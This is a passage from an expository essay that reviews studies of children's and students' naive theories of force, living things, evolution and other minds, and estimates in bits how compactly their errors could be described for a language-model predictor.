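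It is also unclear what the interviews measured, because the questions used the Greek word *dynamis*, which means strength and power as well as force. A five-year-old who says that a big stone has *dynamis* may be using the word correctly, and would perhaps agree with a physicist about how the stone moves. Ioannides and Vosniadou treat the meaning of the word as a small theory in itself. diSessa and colleagues object that a word usually has several senses and at best fits into a theory of how things work. But they thought it plausible that people's theories, if they have any, would limit how they use the word, and they were willing to test the claim on those terms.

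### The American replication

Vosniadou encouraged diSessa to run a similar study in the United States. diSessa and colleagues interviewed 30 children and teenagers: nine preschoolers, nine elementary pupils, six middle-school pupils and six high-school students. None of the high-school students had taken physics, and none of the younger ones remembered any lessons about force. The researchers left out the questions about balloons and arranged the rest in ten sets. In each set, they asked about a force on one stone, then about a force on another, and then how the two compared.

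They also tried to make the scoring more generous than the original. They kept the leeway in the Greek scoring and ignored pupils' explanations, which left fewer ways to miss. A set with any wrong answers counted as one miss, so scores ran from 0 to 10, and they assigned each person to the meaning with the fewest misses.

diSessa and colleagues expected results much like the Greek ones, but only five of their 30 American participants fully matched any meaning. All five matched "gravity and other forces", which in this scoring required little more than mentioning gravity every time. The researchers then allowed two misses out of ten and excluded the preschoolers. Ten of the remaining 21 participants now matched a meaning, nine of them in the gravity category. Only one American matched any of the other six meanings, which had described 73 of the 105 Greek pupils.

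They had some reason to leave out the preschoolers, because several seemed to be playing a game. One attributed forces to "little lobsters", and another began by asking what the interviewer meant by force. Another reason they give, that their preschoolers were about two years younger than the youngest Greek group, is weaker because the mean ages were only four months apart (5 years 1 month and 5 years 5 months).

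Perhaps the Americans held a few shared meanings that the Greek list didn't include. To check, diSessa and colleagues treated each person's answers as a candidate meaning and compared them with everyone else's, counting two people as a match if they differed on no more than two sets. They found 11 matching pairs. Random answers would produce about 0.02, so the answers clearly had some pattern. But if all 30 people had held one of seven meanings, diSessa and colleagues calculate that there should have been at least 55 matches, although spreading 30 people as evenly as possible over seven meanings gives 50. If a tenth of the people held no consistent meaning, the minimum would be 39. They estimate that 15 to 20 models would fit their data better than seven would.

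That estimate covers only the 30 people sampled, and a larger sample would presumably include more models. Thirty people form 435 pairs, of which 11, or about one in 40, matched. If every model were equally common in the population, that rate would imply about 40 models. The figure is rough because it rests on 11 matching pairs and includes the preschoolers, whose answers varied most.

### Many meanings, or a few held unsteadily

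Both estimates assume that people answer reliably, but the replication gives some reason to doubt this. The interviewers asked about a large rock on the ground three times, alternating between "force" and "push or pull", so two of the three questions had identical wording. Among the 21 older subjects, two (9.5%) gave different answers to the two wordings, while four (19%) changed their answer to the identical question. Restricting the analysis to questions about "force" hardly changed how many people fitted a meaning, and neither did removing the comparison questions that weren't in the Greek study. The change of wording therefore doesn't explain why the two studies differ, but people's inconsistent answers might.

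Suppose everyone holds one of the seven meanings and occasionally slips. For two answers to the same question to disagree 19% of the time, people would have to slip on about 11% of their answers. If the three answers in a set go wrong together, 92% of people would still come within two misses of their own meaning, compared with 42% if the answers go wrong separately. The observed figure is ten out of 21, or 48%.

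The slips would also hide matches between people. Of the 50 pairs that share a meaning, about 35 would still match if the answers in a set went wrong together, but only about four would if they went wrong separately. diSessa and colleagues found 11 matches, which is between these numbers. Their results could therefore have come from a population with seven meanings and a fairly high slip rate, or from one with 40 meanings and fewer slips. The slip rate comes from one question and 21 people, so we can't use it to tell which is right.

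The same rate makes the Greek result harder to understand. A pupil who slips on 11% of answers would answer 27 questions without a slip only about 5% of the time. The leeway in the scoring would raise that figure, but hardly to 89%. Either the Greek pupils were much more consistent than the Americans, or the scoring hid their slips. diSessa and colleagues raise the second possibility, since the Greek scorers judged each group of answers as a whole and may have chosen the category that fitted best. They also suggest that their own interviewers may have given people more time to reconsider. They call the contrast "unsettling" and say they don't understand it.

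### Questions that the meanings don't cover

P-prims should change people's answers in predictable places, unlike slips, which should be haphazard. After the ten sets, diSessa and colleagues asked each person 14 more sets of questions with real objects, choosing situations where their earlier work predicted a change.

In one pair of questions, a ball goes round in a circle on the end of a string, and another goes round inside a circular tube. To a physicist the two are alike, since something pushes or pulls each ball toward the center. They also match in size, motion, stability and every other feature used in the seven meanings. But 12 of the 18 older subjects who answered, or 67%, said the forces were different. Six of them said one force was stronger or was the only one, and all six chose the string, as diSessa and colleagues had expected. The other six said only that the forces were different.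 The eight people from the gravity category split three ways, so the category was little help in predicting a person's answer.

Another set used two wooden blocks, one leaning on the other. The blocks push on each other equally, but diSessa and colleagues expected people to see the leaning block as active and to give it the greater force. Thirteen of 19 people changed their answer depending on which block was leaning, including seven of the eight in the gravity category. Only half of those eight showed the expected pattern, and two showed the reverse. When the researchers also distinguished between a small force and no force, the eight people gave seven different patterns of answers.

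Some subjects expressed an idea about a struck bell that is not on the Greek list. About half of the older subjects said there was a force in or around the ringing bell, and most of them called it vibration. Several described it as spreading outward by itself, which is neither a property of a heavy or moving object nor a push by one thing on another.

The interviewer laid a yo-yo on its edge with the string coming off the bottom and asked which way it would roll if someone gently pulled the string to the right. All six high-school students said it would roll left, because pulling the string would spin it that way. It actually rolls right, toward the pull. Only three of the eight elementary pupils made this mistake. Yet everyone, at every age, had said that a block moves the way you push it. The older students had apparently all learned to make the same distinction between things that spin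 and things that don't.

These results are hard to attribute to slips, because most of the changes came where diSessa and colleagues had predicted them. They also don't show that every person has a private collection of fragments. People share some triggers, such as the one behind the yo-yo error, which a predictor can cover with a single entry. For the leaning blocks, it needs almost one entry per person.

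Defenders of framework theories could reply that the seven meanings were meant to cover only when a force exists and roughly how big it is. Ioannides and Vosniadou call such frameworks "narrow but relatively coherent". diSessa and colleagues answer that to learn physics, students must also change their ideas about other matters, such as how forces combine and what they cause. That is a reasonable objection to a theory of learning. As a description of people's answers, the seven meanings predict much less about new questions than about the original 27.

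### Five countries and two Turkish cities

Douglas Clark and several colleagues then ran a series of studies to find out why the two earlier ones disagreed. *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence* (Clark, Menekse and colleagues, 2013) recounts the series. In 2009 Gokhan Ozdemir and Clark put the ten American question sets to pupils in Turkey and scored the answers by both the Greek and the American schemes. The Turkish pupils were more consistent than the Americans and less consistent than the Greeks, but closer to the Americans. The difference in scoring schemes did not explain the gap.

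In 2011 Clark, Cynthia D'Angelo and Sharon Schleigh repeated the exercise with 201 students in the United States, Mexico, China, the Philippines and Turkey. They again applied both schemes to the same interviews, and the choice of scheme again made too little difference to explain the original disagreement. Students in different countries differed somewhat in how consistent they were and in which meanings they favored, but these differences were also far too small to explain it. The results were closer overall to those of diSessa and colleagues than to the Greek ones.

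The Greek study is therefore the outlier, though not necessarily wrong. The later studies all used the ten American sets, so none repeated the original 27 questions. Clark, D'Angelo and Schleigh suggested that the questionnaire might matter, and so might what students thought the interviewer wanted. A pupil may try to give the same kind of answer throughout if the interview seems like a test, but try out different ideas if it seems like a conversation.

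Clark and colleagues next asked whether schooling could explain the smaller differences between places. Language seemed unlikely to be the main cause, because students at different American schools had also favored different meanings, though nearly all spoke English as their first language. American schools vary a great deal in what they teach, while Turkey has a national curriculum with the same textbooks everywhere. If schooling matters most, pupils in different Turkish cities should give similar answers.

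The 78 students compared came from two cities, a large, cosmopolitan center of government and a smaller industrial city in the southeast. Their interviews came from the 2009 and 2011 studies, and the same coders scored both sets. Students from the two cities didn't differ significantly in how consistent they were or in what they meant by force. Students of different ages did differ, and so did high-school students specializing in different subjects, who had all taken the same courses up to the ninth grade.

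This only loosely fits the idea that schooling matters. With about eight students per city at each of the younger ages, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the cities. Clark and colleagues argue that it was large enough because it detected the expected differences between ages, but five-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds differ far more than two cities are likely to. The cities also share a language and much of a culture, so similar answers wouldn't show that the curriculum was the reason.

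### Whether teaching causes the fragmentation

Vosniadou's general answer to evidence of inconsistency is that science lessons produce much of it. In *Conceptual Change from the Framework Theory Side of the Fence*, Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013) distinguish two possible outcomes when children add a lesson to a framework it contradicts.

Some children don't notice or don't mind the contradiction, and end up with fragments. Others change the new information to fit what they already believe. This produces a synthetic conception, a wrong but internally consistent idea that combines a lesson with an older belief. For example, some children say that the sun and moon stand still on opposite sides of a turning earth, so it is day on the side facing the sun and night on the side facing the moon. They have accepted that the earth turns but still believe that the moon has something to do with night.

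Most of the Greek ninth graders' ideas about force look synthetic in this sense. Their lessons had covered Newton's mechanics, and 27 of the 30 held a meaning that included pushes or gravity. But nearly all of them still thought that a thrown stone carries an impetus, a force from the thrower's hand, and had added gravity to that idea.

If teaching also produces fragments, inconsistent pupils should be rare before lessons begin and more common afterwards. In the Greek study, their share fell overall. Two of the 15 kindergartners fitted no meaning of force, as did six of the 30 fourth graders, four of the 30 sixth graders and none of the 30 ninth graders. diSessa and colleagues point out this problem for the theory. One defense of the theory is that Ioannides and Vosniadou use "fragmentation" partly to mean the growing number of separate ideas within a pupil's meaning, and that number did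 grow. But a ninth grader who applies three ideas, each to its own kind of situation, is still predictable.

The American results are also hard to reconcile with this reply. By their own account, these children had learned nothing about force in school, so most of them should still have had their original, coherent framework. But at most two of the nine elementary pupils came within two misses of any meaning, compared with all six of the high-school students. The comparison isn't decisive, because the high-school students all fell into the vague gravity category, and children hear about gravity from parents, books and television long before they take a physics class. The Americans mentioned gravity more often than the Greeks did. If hearing about gravity in this way counts as instruction, Vosniadou's explanation could still be right, but it would be hard to find any children to test it on.

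Vosniadou and Skopeliti add that some inconsistency comes from the framework itself, which is too loose to determine every answer. This is plausible, but it weakens the theory's predictions, since inconsistency would now be expected both before and after teaching. They also predict, more specifically, that fragments and synthetic conceptions will appear where a lesson conflicts with an existing belief. A study could test this by interviewing the same children before and after lessons that conflict with their beliefs and lessons that don't. The force studies can't show the effect of a lesson because they all compared different children at different ages.

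### How many theories a predictor would have to store

Taken at face value, the Greek study implies that a predictor needs seven meanings of "force", and the American one implies perhaps 40. If each takes about 400 bits to state, roughly the length of McCloskey's two sentences, seven take 2,800 bits and 40 take 16,000, or two kilobytes. Either amount is negligible for a large language model. The number of meanings also makes little difference to the description of each person, since picking out one of seven equally common meanings takes 2.8 bits and one of 40 takes 5.3.

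Recording a person's slips takes more bits than recording which meaning the person holds. For the 20 yes-or-no questions in the American interviews, two in each set, copying out one person's answers takes 20 bits. If people slip on 11% of their answers, correcting the slips takes about half a bit per question, or 10 bits in all. Adding the bits needed to identify the meaning brings the total to about 13 per person if there are seven possible meanings and 15 if there are 40. The two studies disagree most sharply on the number of meanings, but this changes the total by only two or three bits. The leeway in the Greek scoring also adds bits, because we can know that a child holds the internal meaning without knowing whether the child sees force in small stones, balloons or neither.

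New situations would also add to the stored description. The string, the tube, the leaning blocks and the bell each require something that the seven meanings don't contain, and such a list has no obvious end.

These totals also depend on the predictor seeing many answers from one person, as an interviewer does, but a writer of ordinary text may mention force only once. A remark that a stone at rest has no force on it because nobody is pushing it fits three of the seven meanings, so a predictor given only this remark can't determine whether the writer would see a force on a stone in flight. Its best guess then depends mostly on how often people who make this remark also say that a stone in flight has a force on it. It can learn that frequency without storing a theory for anyone.

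## Developmental studies of how children reason about living things and minds

Force may be an unfair test of naive theories, since a five-year-old has much less reason to think about it than about animals, food and other people. Many of the psychologists who defend naive theories have worked on those topics. If children organize any of their untaught knowledge around a few assumptions, it should be their knowledge of these topics.

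### Animals compared with people

In *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985), Susan Carey argued that young children tie the idea of an animal to wants and goals because they have no separate theory of living things. They explain eating and sleeping as they explain other behavior, and they understand animals by comparing them with people. By about the age of ten, they have reorganized these ideas and see people as one kind of animal among many, and eating as something a body does to stay alive.

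Carey's main evidence came from an experiment described in *Humans (really) are animals*. The experimenter told some children that people have an unfamiliar body part, such as an omentum, and told others that dogs do, then asked what else has one. Four-year-olds who had learned about people said that many other animals have one too, but those who had learned about dogs mostly didn't extend it to other animals. Older children and adults extended it broadly in both cases. Researchers have found the same change with age in several other cities.

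The four-year-olds' answers would follow from a single assumption that an animal has whatever people have, to the extent that it resembles people. A child who assumed this would have little reason to extend a fact about dogs to other animals, because the standard of comparison is people. Predicting the answers would require that assumption and some measure of how closely each animal resembles a person, which a predictor needs for other purposes anyway.

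However, not all children start out this way. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* concludes from the experimental results that children acquire a human-centered view of animals where they have little contact with animals. Patricia Herrmann, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin reported in 2010 that city five-year-olds show Carey's pattern but city three-year-olds don't. The five-year-olds had presumably learned it, perhaps from stories. In *Humans (really) are animals*, city five-year-olds read a picture book about bears just before the task. Those whose book showed bears living like people gave the human-centered answers, while those who read a realistic animal book extended the new property from animals as well as from humans. A picture book is unlikely to reorganize a child's concepts in a few minutes, so these children could probably already reason both ways, and the book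 prompted one of them.

The children may also have been drawing conclusions from the experimenter's choice of animal. *Young Children's Inductive Inferences Within Animals*, a study of films with humanized animals, found that children rarely extended a property from lizards to people, whichever film they had watched. It suggests that children expect to learn about animals from the human case, so when an adult talks about lizards instead, they infer that people don't have the property. This could explain why children don't extend a property from dogs to people, but it explains less well why Carey's four-year-olds also didn't extend it to other animals.

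### Food, air and a life force

Kayoko Inagaki and Giyoo Hatano, working in Japan, thought that children develop a theory of living things by about the age of six, earlier than Carey had claimed. In their account, the theory's central idea is vitalism, the belief that living things take in a vital force from food, water and air, and that this force keeps them active, makes them grow and protects them from illness.

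In *Young Children's Understanding of the Mind-Body Distinction* (1993), Inagaki and Hatano asked six-year-olds, eight-year-olds and adults to choose among three explanations of bodily processes. When asked why we eat every day, for example, they could answer that we want tasty food, that the stomach takes in vital power from the food, or that the stomach and bowels change the food so that the body can absorb it. The six-year-olds chose explanations based on vital power 54% of the time and those based on wants about 25% of the time. The older participants mostly chose the physical mechanism.

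Six-year-olds chose the answer based on wants only 25% of the time. This is a problem for Carey's original claim, because children who explained the body by wants should have chosen that answer far more often. (Carey later accepted that the change comes earlier.) The children chose vital power 54% of the time, but this is weaker evidence that they hold a vitalist theory. A random choice among three answers takes 1.58 bits to describe, and knowing how often six-year-olds chose each answer reduces the average only to 1.45 bits. A vitalist theory would save more if some children chose vital power nearly every time, but group averages can't show whether they did. Choosing "vital power" from a list also takes less understanding than thinking of it.

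Vitalism is as compact as McCloskey's impetus theory. It can be stated in two sentences that explain why a hungry animal stops growing, why a sick child should eat and why a plant wilts without water. These sentences don't explain how food becomes vital force, a question children are rarely asked.

Children's errors about what is alive seem to follow from an even shorter rule, that living things are those that move. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* reports that preschoolers classify moving nonliving objects as alive and living things that don't move as not alive. Undergraduates tend to do the same when they have to answer quickly. Alzheimer's patients do it even with plenty of time, and they define life by motion when asked. This rule doesn't fit very well with vitalism, since a child who held both could think that water gives a plant the force to grow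 and also that the plant isn't alive. Each rule would take only a few words to write down, but together they would form a short list rather than a theory.

### Where species come from

In *Do Children have Epistemic Constructs about Explanatory Frameworks*, Samarapungavan and Wiers (1994) found more consistency when they asked children about the origin of species. They interviewed 35 pupils in the Dutch city of Hoofddorp, roughly half of them about nine years old and the rest about twelve, for an average of 50 minutes each. The children answered 16 questions, put pictures of animals on time lines and drew family trees for living species. Two judges scored each answer separately, then read all of a child's answers together to decide which explanatory framework, if any, the child was using.

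| Framework | Central belief | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Pure essentialist | Every species has always existed, with little or no change | 9 |
| Dinosaur essentialist | Each species descends from a bigger "dinosaur" version of itself | 8 |
| Essentialist with spontaneous generation | Each original species grew from its own tiny seed or particle | 5 |
| Creationist | God made each species, and it has stayed the same | 3 |
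| Evolutionary | Small sea creatures gradually gave rise to different kinds of animal | 3 |
| Mixed | None consistently | 7 |

Of the 35 children, 28 (80%) used a consistent framework, and 22 of those were essentialists, who believe that each species has a fixed inner nature. Even the three children with an evolutionary framework got the mechanism wrong. They thought giraffes had stretched their necks by straining to reach leaves and that their babies were then born with longer necks.

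Essentialism accounts for the questions children wouldn't answer as well as those they did. Jasper, who was 11, said the giraffe's neck had always been there and the question made no sense. Jan, who was eight, called it "a rotten question" because nobody in the world could answer it. Both reactions are reasonable for someone who thinks species have always existed. Of the 22 essentialists, 17 treated questions about origins as beyond what biology could explain. They also dismissed differences within a species. Roel, who was 12, said people's eye color wasn't important.

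The five frameworks could be stated in a few hundred words, and a consistent child's framework could then be identified with about 2.2 bits. As in the Greek study of force, though, the judges chose a framework after reading all the answers. Their 93% agreement shows that they applied the categories in the same way, but not that a child would apply the same framework to new questions. *Children's Thoughts on the Origin of Species* (Samarapungavan and Wiers, 1997) is apparently a longer report on the same interviews, and its abstract attributes consistent frameworks only to "several children".

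Samarapungavan and Wiers presented their results as evidence against knowledge in pieces, but, as diSessa and colleagues note, they also said that the different topics and methods make the comparison difficult. The topic could matter a great deal, because children see things pushed, dropped and thrown every day and could form many separate ideas from the experience, but they never see a species begin. They may answer questions about the origin of species consistently because they know so little about it and apply one assumption to every question. Adults have had more time to pick up other ideas, and *How museum visitors reason about evolution* found that every adult visitor it studied mixed intuitive, evolutionary and creationist explanations.

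### A species that changes as a whole

Older students have usually heard of Darwin, but many seem to have kept the essentialist assumption. In Darwin's theory, the members of a species differ, some leave more offspring than others, and the mix of traits in the population changes. *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution* (Shtulman, 2006) contrasts this with "transformational" reasoning, in which the species has a common essence and the essence itself changes. On this view, if moths need to become darker, every moth will have offspring slightly darker than itself. Most evolutionary theorists before Darwin thought similarly.

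Shtulman gave a 30-question test to 29 high school students, 13 college students, and, for comparison, three biologists. The questions covered variation, inheritance, adaptation, domestication, the origin of species, and extinction. The instructions told everyone to answer according to Darwin's theory, whether or not they believed it. In one task, people shaded rows of moths to show how a population might have changed over the nineteenth century. Shading that followed Darwin's theory showed a few dark moths at first and more in each later row, while transformational shading darkened all the moths together. Of the 45 people, 22% drew something close to the Darwinian pattern and 47% something close to the transformational one.

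Each Darwinian answer scored +1, each transformational answer –1 and each ambiguous answer 0. For 89% of people, total scores on at least four of the six topics had the same sign, but this would be expected for 69% of people if coin tosses had decided the signs. The stronger evidence is that 71% of people had the same sign on five or six topics, compared with 22% expected from coin tosses.

That result still doesn't show that the wrong answers formed a theory. A student who understands natural selection will tend to score above zero on every topic, and one who doesn't will tend to score below zero, whatever the reason for the errors. It is hard to distinguish a consistent theory from consistent ignorance with this scoring, because quite different mistakes get the same score on many questions.

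One set of five questions shows how much detail is lost in the scoring. Each question asked which explanation of a group's improvement was most like Darwin's explanation of adaptation. For example, a basketball team might win more games because more people tried out for the same number of places, which resembles selection. Alternatively, the players might have grown, they might have practiced harder, or anyone who plays for more than one season might improve. Shtulman counted the last three answers as transformational. When people were grouped statistically by their answers to the whole test, 11 understood selection, including the biologists, and 19 were transformationists. The first group chose the selection answer every time. On average, the transformationists chose it on 0.3 of the five questions, automatic improvement on 2.0, growth on 1.7 and deliberate effort on 1.0.

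At those rates, each of a transformationist's answers takes 1.77 bits to describe, compared with 2 bits for a random choice among four options. Knowing that a student is a transformationist makes the correct answer less likely but doesn't help much in predicting which wrong answer the student will choose. Shtulman also found that transformationists rarely kept to one kind of analogy, so knowing more about the individual student wouldn't help much either. Correct understanding seems to compress better than misconceptions here, although some of that advantage is guaranteed because each question has one right answer and three wrong ones.

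The label "transformationist" is also more informative for some topics than for others. On a scale from –5 to 5, transformationists averaged –4.5 for adaptation but only –0.9 for domestication. The remaining 15 students had apparently learned two correct ideas, that the fittest survive and that parents don't pass on traits acquired during life, and added them to a mostly transformational view. Shtulman compares this to Vosniadou's synthetic conceptions. A predictor could describe these students fairly briefly, as transformationists with two corrections.

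Shtulman accepts that few of the students had thought about these questions before, and that they may not hold a theory if a theory has to be explicit and closely integrated. On a looser definition, any consistent set of explanatory beliefs counts. The data support a position between these two. The assumption that a species changes as a unit explains which answers students reject, but what they choose instead depends on other ideas.

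### Three habits behind many errors

Errors across a wider range of biology may be linked by something looser than a theory. John Coley and Kimberly Tanner proposed that three habits of thought produce many misconceptions that seem unrelated. Teleological thinking means explaining things by their purpose, as in the claim that zebras developed stripes to avoid predators. Essentialist thinking means assuming that an inner nature determines outward features, which suggests that cells that look different must contain different DNA. Anthropocentric thinking means treating other living things like people, which suggests that plants get their food from the soil because people get theirs from outside their bodies.

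Coley and Tanner (2015), in *Relations between Intuitive Biological Thinking and Biological Misconceptions in Biology Majors and Nonmajors*, asked 137 undergraduates whether they agreed with six misconceptions and why. According to Northeastern University's *Why biology students have misconceptions about science*, 93% of the 69 biology majors and 98% of the 68 other students agreed with at least one. These totals could arise even if fewer than half the students agreed with each misconception. If answers to the six statements were independent, an agreement rate of about 36% per statement would produce the majors' total, and about 48% would produce the other students'.

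More importantly, students' written reasons tended to reflect the habit that Coley and Tanner had linked to each misconception. The association was stronger in biology majors, which led Coley and Tanner to ask whether biology courses might reinforce the habits. But a student who agrees that stripes developed to avoid predators will naturally mention avoiding predators when asked why. To show that a habit underlies several errors, researchers need to find that students who make one of the errors are more likely to make the others.

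Stern, Kampourakis and colleagues (2018), in *Undergraduate Biology Students' Teleological and Essentialist Misconceptions*, asked first-year biology students whether they agreed with three teleological and three essentialist statements, and why. Students' agreement with a statement correlated with the reasons they gave for it (0.21 to 0.67), but agreement with one statement barely predicted agreement with another of the same type. Across both agreement and written reasons, the correlations between different statements of the same type ranged from –0.21 to 0.22. Even the highest of these accounts for less than 5% of the variation in students' answers, so knowing that a student endorsed one of these errors would help very little in predicting whether they endorsed another.

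This doesn't rule out the habits. A student may tend to look for purposes but know enough about photosynthesis to reject the statement that plants make oxygen so that animals can breathe, while knowing less about camouflage. Three statements are also a small sample for measuring any habit. Even so, if knowledge of each topic determines whether a habit leads to an error, a predictor needs to store what the student knows about each topic as well as the three habits.

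Coley, Betz and colleagues (2017), in *Relations Between Intuitive Biological Thought and Scientific Misconceptions*, measured these habits of thinking separately from the misconceptions, again with 137 students. Teleological thinking predicted teleological misconceptions, and both teleological and anthropocentric thinking predicted anthropocentric ones. None of the three habits predicted essentialist misconceptions. The patterns were similar for biology majors and other students, which weakens the suggestion that biology courses reinforce the habits.

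The results of the largest recent study are also mixed. In *Spontaneous Anthropocentric Language Use in University Students' Explanations of Biological Concepts*, Nielson, Pitt and colleagues (2025), including Coley and Tanner, asked 807 students at two American universities open questions about five core concepts. Most students used language that fitted at least one of the habits, but how often varied by concept. Students who used such language agreed more strongly with misconceptions, although Nielson and colleagues found that human-centered language accounted for this relationship.

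These habits may not all be mistakes. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, points out that explanations by natural selection are teleological in one sense, since a trait can exist because of what it does. The mistake is to assume that the trait was designed. A student who agrees that animals have camouflage to avoid predators may be thinking of selection or of a plan, and a questionnaire that records only agreement can't distinguish the two. *Processing misconceptions* (2023) makes a similar point about "need". Organisms that can't meet their needs do die, so the idea is sensible until someone uses it to explain where a new trait comes from. The article applies knowledge in pieces to biology and argues that researchers seldom test whether a misconception is stable across situations, and that when they do, they often find it less stable than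 they had assumed.

A short list of assumptions can describe what many errors across biology have in common, but it is much worse at predicting which errors a particular person will make.

### What another person will believe

Children's errors about other minds are much easier to predict, at least on the false-belief test. The candy-box question that Chandra and colleagues modeled is one version of this test. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the best-known version in *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1983). A boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and leaves the room. While he is away, his mother moves it to a different cupboard. The children had to say where Maxi would look for it when he came back. None of the three-year-olds correctly pointed to the original cupboard in both stories they heard, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

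Wellman, Cross and Watson combined the results of 178 studies in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (2001). At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. By about three years and eight months they were right half the time, and they continued to improve. Some changes to the task, such as giving the mother a reason to trick Maxi, made it easier, and children in some countries improved earlier than in others, but the overall course of development was the same. Age, country and four features of the task accounted for 55% of the variation in results.

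Children who guessed or didn't understand the question would choose the right cupboard about half the time. The youngest children are wrong 80% of the time, so something systematic is producing their answers. One short assumption, that people believe whatever is true, would be enough to produce them. An answer that is wrong 80% of the time takes 0.72 bits to describe, while at the age when children are right half the time, it takes a full bit. The meta-analysis can't show whether individual children waver at that age or switch quickly, some earlier than others. If they switch quickly, an observer who had already seen one of a child's answers could predict the next quite well.

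Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued in *Why the Child's Theory of Mind Really Is a Theory* (1992) that this change resembles a change of scientific theory. Beliefs and desires, like forces, are unobservable things that people use to explain and predict what they can see. Two-year-olds explain actions mainly by what people want and see. At three, children talk about beliefs but generally treat them as copies of the world. They understand only later that a belief represents the world and can misrepresent it.

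Gopnik and Wellman's case depends largely on children making the same error in different tasks. After finding the pencil in the candy box, many three-year-olds are also wrong about their own earlier belief, and say they had expected a pencil all along. Shown a sponge painted to look like a rock, many say it looks like a sponge, or that it really is a rock, because they don't separate how a thing looks from what it is. Some three-year-olds who can't predict that Maxi will look in the wrong place can explain his mistake afterwards by saying what he thought. Gopnik and Wellman compare this to scientists who patch an old theory to fit an awkward result before abandoning the theory.

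Three-year-olds' errors on tasks about other people's beliefs, the child's own past beliefs, and appearances follow from much the same assumption, so they can be described briefly. But the tasks are closely related and cover a small part of what children think about minds.

### Theory, module or simulation

Errors that can be described compactly don't have to come from a theory. Alan Leslie argued that children are born with a specialized mechanism, or module, for thinking about mental states, which begins to work in the second year of life. His evidence included pretend play. A toddler who sees a parent use a banana as a telephone has to keep what the parent is pretending separate from what bananas really are. In Leslie's account, the module leads children to assume by default that other people's beliefs are true. To answer the question about Maxi correctly, a child has to suppress that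 assumption, which three-year-olds aren't yet good at doing.

The module account predicts the same wrong answer as Gopnik and Wellman's, and it is at least as compact. The predictor needs the default and some measure of how hard it is to suppress in a given task. Gopnik and Wellman hold that the child's concept of belief changes with age, while Leslie holds that the concept is there from the start and the child's ability to use it changes. Wellman, Cross and Watson took their results as evidence for Gopnik and Wellman's view, because the youngest children still made errors on easier tasks. Brian Scholl and Leslie replied that the module account also predicts improvement with age, so the meta-analysis can't be used to decide between the two. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants look longer when someone acts against their own false belief, as Leslie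 would expect, but later attempts to repeat infant studies of this kind have had mixed results.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in *Interpretation Psychologized* (1989) that people can often predict another person's decision by simulation, without a theory or a module full of rules. They imagine having the other person's beliefs and desires, use their own decision-making to reach a decision without acting on it, and attribute that decision to the other person. For example, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about two travelers who reached the airport half an hour late because of the same traffic jam. One learned that his flight had left on time, and the other that his had been delayed and had left five minutes earlier. 96% of people said that the second traveler would be more upset. Goldman doubted that they all knew a law about near misses, and suggested that they could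 instead imagine how they would feel.

On this account, errors occur when people fail to set aside what they themselves know or want. A three-year-old knows where the chocolate is, and that knowledge affects the child's simulation of Maxi. The rule for the errors is again short, but using it requires a working model of how people make decisions. Children already have one, whereas a language model has to learn it from text. The language model needs to learn this anyway to predict what people will do and say, so the errors themselves would add few bits.

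Children's mistakes about their own past beliefs are hard for simulation theory to explain, because a child shouldn't have to simulate what they thought a minute ago. Wellman, Cross and Watson found that children did no better on questions about their own false beliefs than on questions about other people's. A defender of simulation theory could reply that remembering a belief one has just given up also requires setting aside what one now knows.

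Adults make errors that are harder to explain in this way. Ellen Langer sold people lottery tickets for a dollar and later asked how much they would accept to give them up. Those who had been handed a ticket wanted about two dollars on average, but those who had chosen their own wanted nearly nine. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols pointed out that this result surprises people who hear about it, though they should have predicted it if they were running their own decision-making on the buyers' situation. Stich and Nichols concluded that people rely on a theory of minds that is wrong about such cases. Defenders of Goldman's view can answer that people imagined the situation in too little detail for the simulation to work. Predicting these errors would then require a record of which details people tend to leave out when they imagine someone else's position, and no short rule for that is available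 yet.

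## Statistical patterns in large sets of wrong answers

In the interview studies, researchers either decided beforehand which theories to look for or chose a theory after reading all of a child's answers. In both cases, their expectations could affect what they found. When several hundred people answer the same fixed questions, a statistician can calculate how many groups they fall into, and what each group tends to answer, without naming any theory first.

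### Counting groups in bits

Latent class analysis sorts people into a few hidden groups, or classes, each with its own typical pattern of answers. A class has a size, which is the share of people in it, and a probability for every option on every question. The method assumes that people in the same class answer different questions independently. The probability of a whole set of answers y1, y2 and so on is therefore

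P(y1, y2, …) = Σ P(c) × P(y1|c) × P(y2|c) × …

where the sum runs over the classes c. A computer searches for the sizes and probabilities that make the real answers as likely as possible. If people hold a few coherent theories, it should find a few classes whose members choose the same theory's answer nearly every time. The invented thirty-question test, with its eight theories, was a model of this kind.

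Adding a class never makes the fit worse, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Most use the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978:

BIC = –2 ln L + k ln n

Here n is the number of people, k is the number of sizes and probabilities in the model, and L is the probability that the model gives to everyone's answers together. The preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC. Dividing the formula by 2 ln 2 gives –log2 L + (k/2) log2 n, which is a two-part code in bits. The first term is the length of the answers given the model, and the second is the length of the model, at half of log2 n bits for each number in it. This length is reasonable because a sample of n people determines a proportion only to within roughly 1/√n, so more precision would waste bits. Rissanen derived the same formula from description length in the same year. The formula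 leaves out terms that don't grow with the sample, so a difference of a few bits shouldn't count for much.

*Children's Mental Models of Prenatal Development* (Van Schijndel, van Es and colleagues, 2018) includes enough detail to follow the calculation. In the study, 317 Dutch primary-school children took a picture test about what babies look like before birth. Six of the questions showed part of a newborn's body, such as a hand or an ear, and asked what it looks like when the baby still has to stay in its mother's belly "for a long, long time". Children could choose an identical part, a smaller copy, an incomplete part or, correctly, a part with a different shape. So few chose the identical part that the researchers combined that option with the smaller copy. The results convert to bits as follows, with the single-class row calculated from the percentage of children who chose each option.

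| Number of classes | Bits for the answers | Bits for the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,550 | 50 | about 2,600 |
| 2 | 1,877 | 104 | 1,981 |
| 3 | 1,792 | 158 | 1,950 |
| 4 | 1,734 | 212 | 1,946 |
| 5 | 1,709 | 266 | 1,975 |

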